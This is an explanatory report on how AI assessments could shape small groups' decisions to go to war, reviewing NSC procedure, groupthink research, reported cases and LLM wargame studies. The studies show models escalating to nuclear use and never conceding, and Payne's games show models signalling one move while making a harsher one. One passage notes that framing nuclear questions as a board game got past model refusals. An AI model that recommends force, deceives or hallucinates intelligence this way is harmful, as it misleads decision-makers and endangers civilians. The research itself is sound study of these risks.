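# How AI advice could change group decisions about going to war

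## How small groups decide on war, and where AI advice enters

In most states, a political leader and a handful of advisers decide together whether to go to war. This decision group works from material that others have prepared, such as intelligence reports, military plans and forecasts of what an adversary will do. Some of that material now comes from artificial intelligence (AI). An AI assessment is a judgement, forecast or recommendation that an AI system wholly or partly produces and that people use in making a decision. Many come from large language models ("models" for short), which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

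Political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades why groups of experienced, well-informed people still make bad decisions. Their explanations mostly concern how members treat one another and their leader, so AI advice could change those interactions as well as what the group knows. An AI assessment might include an objection that no member dares to raise, but it might also give the leader another reason to do what he already wanted.

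### The National Security Council and the path of an option

The United States has published its arrangements in unusual detail. Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947. Before the Second World War, presidents coordinated foreign and military policy informally, according to the Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*. Federal law now gives seats on the council to the vice-president and the secretaries of state, defence, treasury and energy. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, attend as advisers without a vote. Presidents can add others, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025. His White House memorandum, *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees*, also sets out how proposals reach him.

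Under that memorandum, an option usually starts in a policy coordination committee, where officials of about assistant-secretary rank from several departments write up possible courses of action. The departments' seconds-in-command, meeting as the Deputies Committee, then check that the analysis is ready for a decision. It next goes to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members vote and the national security adviser chairs. The committee has a consensus if every voting member present backs the same option or abstains. Otherwise, the dispute goes to the full council under the president. NSC staff have to condense the options along the way and report the principals' disagreements faithfully, so the president ends up reading a summary of summaries. The council only advises the president, who is free to ignore its advice.

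Presidents often use smaller groups for sensitive matters. John F. Kennedy managed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis through an ad hoc group, and Joe Biden's staff convened "small group" versions of the regular committees. Trump has gone further. *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), a Ynet article based on a CNN investigation, reports that he cut the NSC staff from about 200 people to fewer than half that number, and that discussions before the war with Iran left out military planners. Two former officials granted that a smaller council can act faster in a crisis.

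Nine advisers joined Trump on 26 February 2026 for the final meeting on whether to attack Iran. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reconstruction by New York Times reporters, lists the press secretary and the White House communications director among them. The director of national intelligence was absent. So were the treasury and energy secretaries, even though both are members of the National Security Council by law and would have to manage any disruption of the oil market. An organisation chart is therefore a poor guide to who decides, and to who would have to see an AI assessment for it to affect the decision.

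### How such groups fail

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to put agreement ahead of testing its plan. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, developed the idea in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American decisions that included the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam. He argued that a cohesive group, one whose members value belonging to it, can come to treat agreement as a goal in itself. The danger grows if the group has cut itself off from outside judgement, if its leader states a preference early, if it has no settled method for comparing options, and if its members come from similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the danger, above all when the group faces an outside threat and members see little hope of finding a better option than the one the leader favours.

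Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and take their own morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype the enemy as too evil to bargain with or too weak to matter. They censor their own doubts and read others' silence as consent. They put pressure on dissenters, and some appoint themselves "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader. The resulting decision has several defects. The group surveys few alternatives and few of its own objectives, does not examine the risks of its preferred course, and never reconsiders options it dropped at the start. It searches poorly for information, attends mainly to what supports the plan, and makes no preparations in case the plan fails. Janis held that these defects make success less likely, but he did not attribute every fiasco to groupthink.

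Experiments support some links of this chain better than others. In 1977 the psychologist Matie Flowers gave teams of students a crisis to resolve. When the leader pushed a view early, teams proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members already knew each other made little difference. At least in the laboratory, the leader's conduct seems to matter more than the group's closeness.

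Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, emphasised bargaining rather than the premature agreement Janis described. His *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis in three ways, treating each government first as a single rational actor, then as a set of organisations following routines, and finally as the scene of bureaucratic politics. In the bureaucratic version, officials who head different agencies compete over the decision, and the outcome, called a "resultant", may be nobody's first choice. Explaining a decision with this model means asking who took part in the bargaining, what each player's office gave him reason to want, how much influence he had and how skilfully he used it, and which official procedure the matter went through.

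Agencies differ in what they know as well as in what they want. The political scientists Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe how, in the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA had information that two known al-Qaeda members had entered the country and the FBI had information about odd events at flight schools, but nobody combined the information. Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's account in 1972, arguing that presidents choose the participants and decide who gets a hearing, so blaming the bureaucracy lets presidents off too lightly. The Iran decision fits Krasner's objection rather well, because the energy secretary was not in the room to bargain.

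Deference to authority means going along with the person in charge regardless of one's own view. It looks like groupthink from outside, but in groupthink members convince themselves that the plan is right, while deferential subordinates still have doubts and don't voice them. In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken traced what they called organisational silence in companies to two beliefs among employees, that speaking up is not worth the effort and that it is dangerous. Both beliefs have counterparts in Washington. A former official told CNN of a "fear of bringing bad news to the president", and Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet if they want to keep their jobs.

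In the reconstruction of the Iran decision, some advisers held back objections for a third reason, a modest view of their own role. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, told Trump in the White House that a joint attack could bring down the Iranian government. American intelligence officers assessed the proposal overnight. They judged that killing the supreme leader and crippling Iran's military reach were achievable, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were not. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump the scenarios for regime change were "farcical". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that a campaign would drain American stocks of munitions and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. But Caine never told Trump the war was a bad idea, because he thought his job was to present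 options and risks. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, also had worries, but kept them out of the larger meetings because she thought the military and intelligence advisers were better placed to speak. Vice-President JD Vance did object openly, then promised his support if Trump went ahead.

This account calls for some caution because it rests on anonymous interviews, and once a war is under way people may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. But Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* supports the broad picture. It argues that the intelligence agencies assessed Iran's capabilities and warned of the regional risks. If so, Trump had the main warnings. But no one in the room except Vance would turn them into a plain recommendation against the war.

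Polythink is the opposite of groupthink, and occurs when a group is so divided that it decides badly or not at all. In Mintz and Wayne's account, members disagree about both the problem and what to do about it. They quarrel, leak information to damage one another, and frame the same facts in opposite ways to win over the leader. They may settle on a lowest-common-denominator compromise. For example, Barack Obama had promised as a candidate to withdraw troops from Iraq in 16 months, some of his commanders wanted 23, and the administration chose 19. If the members can't agree at all, the existing policy continues.

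Mintz and Wayne also propose a way to measure where a group lies between groupthink and polythink. Each member has a decision matrix made up of the options they consider (do nothing, impose sanctions, negotiate, attack) and the criteria they use to judge those options (military, diplomatic, economic, political). The group leans towards groupthink if its members' options and criteria are identical, and towards polythink if they barely overlap. Good decisions tend to come from the middle. The measure is useful for thinking about AI because an AI assessment can add an option or criterion that no member had, or give every member the same ones.

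### Two routes for AI advice

Most public argument about military AI concerns weapons. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that attention should shift from the battlefield to how leaders decide whether to fight. Leaders make that decision before anyone picks a target, and an error then leads to all the harm that follows. Yet the declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 deals with weapons systems, as do the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Erskine and Miller think this earlier stage is neglected partly because a program that drafts a forecast does not look like a weapon, and partly because of secrecy and governments' dislike of outside limits on how they deliberate. The United States, Britain and France, among others, have gone further on nuclear weapons by pledging that humans will keep control of any decision to use them. But a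 president who ordered a nuclear strike after reading a mistaken AI forecast would still be keeping that pledge.

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could affect the start of a war. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine starts the fighting by responding without waiting for a person, for instance to a cyberattack. The other is decision support, in which AI supplies predictions or recommendations and people decide. All AI advice to a decision group is decision support, and it can reach the group through staff or directly.

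On the staff route, AI output enters intelligence products and military options before any member of the group sees them. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret the world for them. Analysts who use a model then delegate part of that work to it. Erskine and Miller think AI already contributes indirectly to decisions on war through its use in collecting and analysing intelligence. The CIA intends to expand this use. "We have to move fast," Ratcliffe said of new technology (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, July 2026).

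Military planning is changing in the same way. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, in which an AI system and human planners drew up courses of action for the same kind of problem. The system took less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of its solutions viable. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their solutions were rated viable. "Viable" meant that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces; the trial did not test whether carrying it out would be wise. Richards and Arrington add that the vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, that the trial lasted only two weeks, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" which experienced planners still had to finish. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans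 intelligence and operational data and produces options for commanders within seconds. These tools serve military headquarters, and nothing published places them in the NSC's committees, but the military options that a president weighs begin in headquarters of this kind.

The last step of the staff route can be very short. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in January, during Iran's crackdown on protesters, Ratcliffe showed Trump secretly obtained videos of the violence on a secure iPad used for intelligence briefings. The report doesn't mention AI, but it shows that a president may see very little of an agency's work and that much depends on who selects it.

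On the direct route, a member of the group consults an AI adviser, a system that he questions as he would a human adviser. A leader can type a question and have an answer in seconds, without a committee and without anyone else seeing the question or the answer. He knows the answer came from a chatbot, but he has no one to check it or to point out that the question was loaded. When material comes up through the staff, several people have already read it, but those who receive it may not know that a model contributed to it.

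Choosing targets during a war is separate from deciding to start one, though news reports often conflate the two. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence platform. The US government has also acknowledged in a federal lawsuit that it used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). Both uses came after the president had ordered the attack.

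AI used for targeting could still affect the decision to go to war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory. A leader who expects fast targeting to shorten a war may be more willing to start one. That effect would come from confidence in the weapons, not from AI advice.

### What is publicly known

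Several heads of government use chatbots, and most of the uses they have admitted to are ordinary. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI tools, and foreign outlets picked up the story (Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, 2025, *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese*). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini during a political dispute in 2026. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI too, but declined to say how.

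The known case that comes closest to a leader taking AI advice on the use of force concerns Venezuela. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes TIME magazine's October 2026 account. In December 2025, Musk came to the Oval Office for an unannounced meeting, and Trump spent hours asking Grok questions. Among other things, he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. In January, Trump ordered the raid that seized Maduro. People celebrated in the streets afterward, and officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

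Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) raises a question that the evidence does not settle. The content of the exchange comes from one unnamed official, and TIME's report carried no response about it from the White House, Musk or xAI, as Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time. Nobody has shown that he was still undecided when he asked, or that a gloomier answer would have changed his decision. If the official is right, though, a president asked Grok directly about the consequences of an operation he went on to order. Erskine and Miller called the more direct use of AI in such decisions speculative in January 2026, and this account makes it less so.

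There is nothing comparable for the attack on Iran. The New York Times reconstruction of the decision, from Netanyahu's presentation to Trump's order on 27 February, does not mention AI. This is weak evidence that AI played no part, because reporters may not have asked about it and the people at the table would have no memory of an analyst using a model. But as of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an AI assessment shaping any government's decision to start hostilities.

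In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal describes asking Anthropic's model Claude, after the fact, for the memo a national security adviser might have written, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. Claude took about four minutes. The memo put the probability of a rapid collapse of the Iranian government at 10 to 15 per cent, a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 per cent, and a stalemate that strengthened Iran's hardliners at 35 to 45 per cent. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and it urged the administration to weigh alternatives first.

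De Waal checked the dates of the sources, but he wrote the prompt knowing how the war had gone, and he asked specifically about Iranian retaliation. An adviser in February might have framed the request differently and received a different memo. Caine had already raised the memo's central warning, the danger to the strait, with Trump before the war, and Trump had dismissed it, assuming that Iran would give in first.

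## What language models recommend in simulated crises

If a model tends to recommend force, its assessment may be biased towards war before anyone in the decision group reads it. Outsiders cannot see what models recommend inside governments, so researchers give models invented crises and record their choices. In one experiment from August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in almost every run, but in another that month it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Both experiments used the same model, so the difference must come from how the researchers set up the question.

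### How a crisis simulation works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a simulation that later researchers have reused. It has eight invented countries, named after colours and loosely resembling real ones, all played by a single language model. In the prompt (the written instructions and background given to a model), the researchers told the model that it was a decision-maker for its country, that AI systems also ran the other countries, and that its actions would have real-world consequences. They did not tell it that it was in a simulation. They also described each country's history and aims. Some countries wanted to overturn the existing order and others wanted to keep it.

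On each turn, the model wrote private reasoning for a country, then chose up to three of 27 actions and could send any number of messages. The actions ranged from trade talks through cyberattacks to a nuclear strike. Each turn represented one day, and a game lasted 14 days. At the end of each day, a second model summarised the consequences, and the next day's prompt included that summary. The researchers scored each country's actions for escalation, from −2 points for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

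All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the simulation began without any conflict. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. The simulated countries built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. All five models are now several generations old.

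In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had national security experts play a two-move game about a clash between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario changed.

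Lamparth and colleagues simulated the teams' decisions in two ways. Sometimes the model wrote out a discussion among the players before giving the team's actions, and sometimes it gave the actions directly. The method changed how aggressive the simulated team was and how many actions it took. But the players in the written discussions hardly interacted, and the results did not reflect their backgrounds and personal preferences. Groupthink and polythink arise from the way members react to one another, and the simulated discussions had little of that interaction.

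### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more detailed simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had better technology and more warheads, while the other, Beta, had a far larger army.

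In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it signalled what it would do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 for his own analysis, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. To simulate accidents at nuclear levels, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a harsher one, and the opponent could not tell.

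By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, and 76 per cent reached a threat against major cities. The first figure covers every option from a tactical strike upwards, including two that are threats, so the share of games in which a weapon went off may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been briefed to fear a first strike. The other two cases were GPT-5.2's and came from the accident rule, which turned a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other into full-scale war.

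Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to unconditional surrender. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

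Payne measured deception by comparing each model's signals with its actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. The models were misleading an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing. Payne did not test whether a model would mislead the government it was working for.

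Deadlines reversed the results for Claude and GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its matches against the other two models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches. In games with one, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2 won these games by escalating. Its most extreme action in a typical open-ended game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically threatened cities or went further. In one 20-turn crisis, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes on turn 19. Payne suspects that training from human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a fixed limit, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

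The deadline effect is less certain than it looks from the numbers, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The games without deadlines were about testing an alliance or a rising power challenging a declining one. The games with deadlines included an enemy plot to overthrow the government and an enemy nuclear strike that seemed hours away. In the briefing for the nuclear strike game, Payne told the models that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

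The rules also help to explain why no model made a concession. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, and the shift grew with the gap between the two actions. A side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that conceded therefore tended to lose territory, and the rules did not allow the game to end in a settlement. In the briefings, Payne also warned that allies would defect if a leader looked weak. A sensible player who wanted to win would rarely have conceded. Still, the rules did not force either side to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance crisis, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even though one of them was slowly losing territory throughout.

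### Results that point the other way

In a wargame about Taiwan that George Mason University ran in December 2023, an AI committee was more cautious than a human one. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how two versions of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, one made up of people and the other played entirely by GPT-4, faced the same crisis. An American destroyer had broken down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces were blocking the ships sent to help it. A team of people played China and responded to each committee separately.

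The human committee threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly reacted to what China did. It proposed high-level talks, and when China attacked an American satellite, it looked into legal remedies. It also suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering propaganda, which the human committee had not considered. Committee members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if an aide or an AI system had raised them. But GPT-4 ignored some questions and mostly stuck to its opening priorities as the crisis changed. Late in the game, after a Chinese build-up, it did signal that it might escalate.

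Despite GPT-4's restraint, the China team escalated against the AI committee. It attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan itself. It backed down against the human committee. Jaffer and Jones think the human committee's aggressive signals deterred China and the AI's cautious ones encouraged it, even though the human committee had privately decided not to defend the islands by force. However, this was only one game, and the players on the China team were Americans who had not been fully isolated from the human committee's discussions. The game shows that a cautious recommendation can be followed by an attack, but not how often this happens.

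Users may also be able to make a model less escalatory. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful opening of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They first changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording and choices are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33.

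They then left the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Adding a summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking others lowered it by 28 per cent. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

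Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict models in national security work are premature, since officials will use them anyway and can learn to prompt them well. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it covered only one model and the changes slowed escalation over the 14 days but did not stop it. The researchers also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, which a leader would want to know before following calmer advice. The changes also help only if users make them, and a leader who wants to attack is unlikely to ask the model to think about de-escalation first.

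*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities who had taken part in training exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. For each country or organisation, players chose one economic, one security and one political action from a short menu. In the first round, models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Gemini and Claude matched the students most often and Grok least often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

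Part of that fall may be due to the method. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, whereas a model given the published prompt has to provide both rounds' decisions in a single answer. Both the models and the students also chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. That makes it hard to attribute the increase to the models, since something in the exercises seems to have led both groups to choose tougher measures.

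The models' explanations sounded peaceful throughout. Solopova and colleagues sorted them by type of argument, and the largest group, about a third, was "strategic stability and de-escalation". That category also covered deterrence and the balance of power, so it could have included arguments for a show of force. An official who judged an AI assessment by its tone might miss that the recommendations were getting harsher.

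### Models asked for advice

Payne's models and those in Rivera and colleagues' simulation played leaders. Experiments that ask a model what a government should do are closer to how a decision group would use one. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and put them to seven models from 2024. In one scenario, a country has rejected a border treaty and is deciding whether to accept its neighbour's position or move troops into the disputed area. The researchers swapped different countries into the scenarios, producing more than 66,000 questions.

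Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. There is no agreed standard for judging whether these recommendations were right. But when models give different advice on the same crisis, a government that buys one of them is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how hawkish its advice will be.

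In August 2026 some of the same researchers published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test on nuclear policy. Eight newer models recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that recommend nuclear threats this readily could help make them seem normal. They had no human answers for comparison, so the study can't show whether experts would have recommended threats more or less often.

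The answers were also unstable. The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, though it did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

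The models' advice varied widely depending on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest figure for any country. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, advice to the United States was more escalatory than advice to China or Russia, possibly because that test counted conventional force and intervention and used older models. Some of the variation between countries may be reasonable, because their nuclear doctrines differ. A quarter of the answers for China that the researchers read closely mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

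In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast nine models as a strategic adviser to Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons whose rival, Beta, has none. He told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In English, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended a launch every time, even when Alpha was already certain to win without one. Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in that situation, but it recommended one in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was about to lose.

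Touchent's test shows whether a model mentions harms that the user has left out. It reveals little about how well a model judges a real crisis, because a launch was always the winning move. When Alpha was winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used words such as "civilians" or "genocide" in 13 of its 30 English answers. It recommended a launch in only one of those 13, compared with 11 of the other 17. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. An official who did the same, perhaps just to get an answer, might also remove some of the model's reluctance.

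### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the nuclear experiments, so they give a rough idea of how much the setting matters.

| Experiment | Role of GPT-5.2 | What counted as success | How often it chose nuclear options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader, over many turns | Gaining territory from a nuclear-armed rival | Reached a tactical strike or a higher option in 64% of its games |
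| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Adviser, answering one question | Nothing specified | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Touchent | Adviser, making one final move | Winning against a rival that could not retaliate | Recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs |

The percentages measure different things, because a model has many chances to cross the nuclear threshold in a game but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, casting a model as an adviser clearly does not make it restrained, since GPT-5.2 was an adviser in both the calmest and the most extreme of these tests. Those two tests differed in the goal they set. Touchent demanded victory and attached no penalty to a nuclear launch, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and let the model decide what mattered.

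Prompt wording and the language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends, though how much depends on the model. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was one possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2, but had no significant effect on most of the other models. Touchent found a much larger effect from language. In the game Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when given the same English prompt and told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests the reason is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Changing the language made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 and several other models, because they launched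 nearly every time.

A fixed list of actions can also make a model look more or less warlike than it is. The nuclear benchmark didn't let models ask for more information, consult allies or make a private offer. When the researchers reran some escalation questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In most of those 12, they combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as holding one option in reserve in case diplomacy failed. Human advisers often give this kind of advice, but a multiple-choice test can't record it.

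In games with many turns, a model's advice can drift because each move becomes part of the situation it faces next. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found that across 90 simulated conflicts, three models accepted more expected civilian casualties when choosing targets in later turns than in earlier ones. A single question about a crisis can't reveal this drift, but a decision group that consults the same system throughout a long crisis might encounter it.

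Finally, results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent tested Sonnet 4.6, so some of the differences in their findings on Claude may reflect changes in training. All the models in these experiments came out before mid-2026. A government that uses a newer model, or adds its own documents and instructions to a model, would have to run its own tests on that system.

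### Playing a leader and advising one

Rivera and colleagues distinguished between models that advise people and models that have the authority to act. Their simulation and Payne's both tested models with the authority to act, yet people often cite them in arguments about AI advice. There are several reasons to be careful about applying the results that way.

A model playing a leader is partly acting out a character. Payne described Premier Beta to the models as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and Gemini made some of its most striking remarks about the value of seeming unpredictable while playing that role. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is a fair point about the differences between models, but it doesn't show how any of them would have behaved without a character to play. A staff officer who asks a model to assess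 a crisis usually doesn't assign it a personality and a reputation to protect.

A leader in these games also has to act on every turn, and the action takes effect at once. An adviser can set out several options, explain the risks of each, or recommend waiting, and people then decide what to do. They might reject an extreme recommendation that a simulation would have carried out. They might also approve it with little thought, which is the danger Rivera and colleagues saw in relying on AI advice. Experiments without human participants can't show which is more likely.

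How a model plays a leader matters more when officials use it to stand in for the adversary, for instance in a wargame that tests a plan. If the model never concedes, planners might drop a plan for coercion that could have worked, or they might conclude that war was unavoidable and prepare to strike first. The simulated enemy could therefore push a decision group towards caution or force, depending on what its members were considering.

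Trump reportedly asked Grok for a forecast about Venezuela, so his question resembles neither kind of test. An optimistic forecast can encourage an attack even if the model doesn't recommend one, and a model may adjust its answer towards what the user seems to want. Of the experiments described here, only Solopova and colleagues' included Grok, and they recorded which actions it chose, not whether its predictions came true. Payne had his models forecast their opponent's next move on every turn and checked those predictions. On average, GPT-5.2 expected less escalation than actually followed and Gemini expected more, while Claude's overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out.

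## How an AI assessment gains authority on its way up

A model's answer affects a decision about force only if someone with authority believes it, and that person may not know that a model produced it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an analyst had prepared it with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account traces the error from the analyst's prompt to the point when aircraft were already in the air.

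### From the prompt to the boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special operations forces in the Pacific. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes the first step, in which the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Manifests need interpretation because many industrial goods have both civilian and military uses. A language model can return a firm identification when the evidence supports only a guess, an error that researchers call a hallucination. Intelligence agencies had known about this weakness for years. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", sometimes insightful but prone to bias and invention.

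Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's sources as saying that the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence". Open-source intelligence is material that anyone can obtain, such as shipping records, and signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. An analyst would normally judge the reliability of each source separately, but a blended answer hides which source supports which part of the conclusion.

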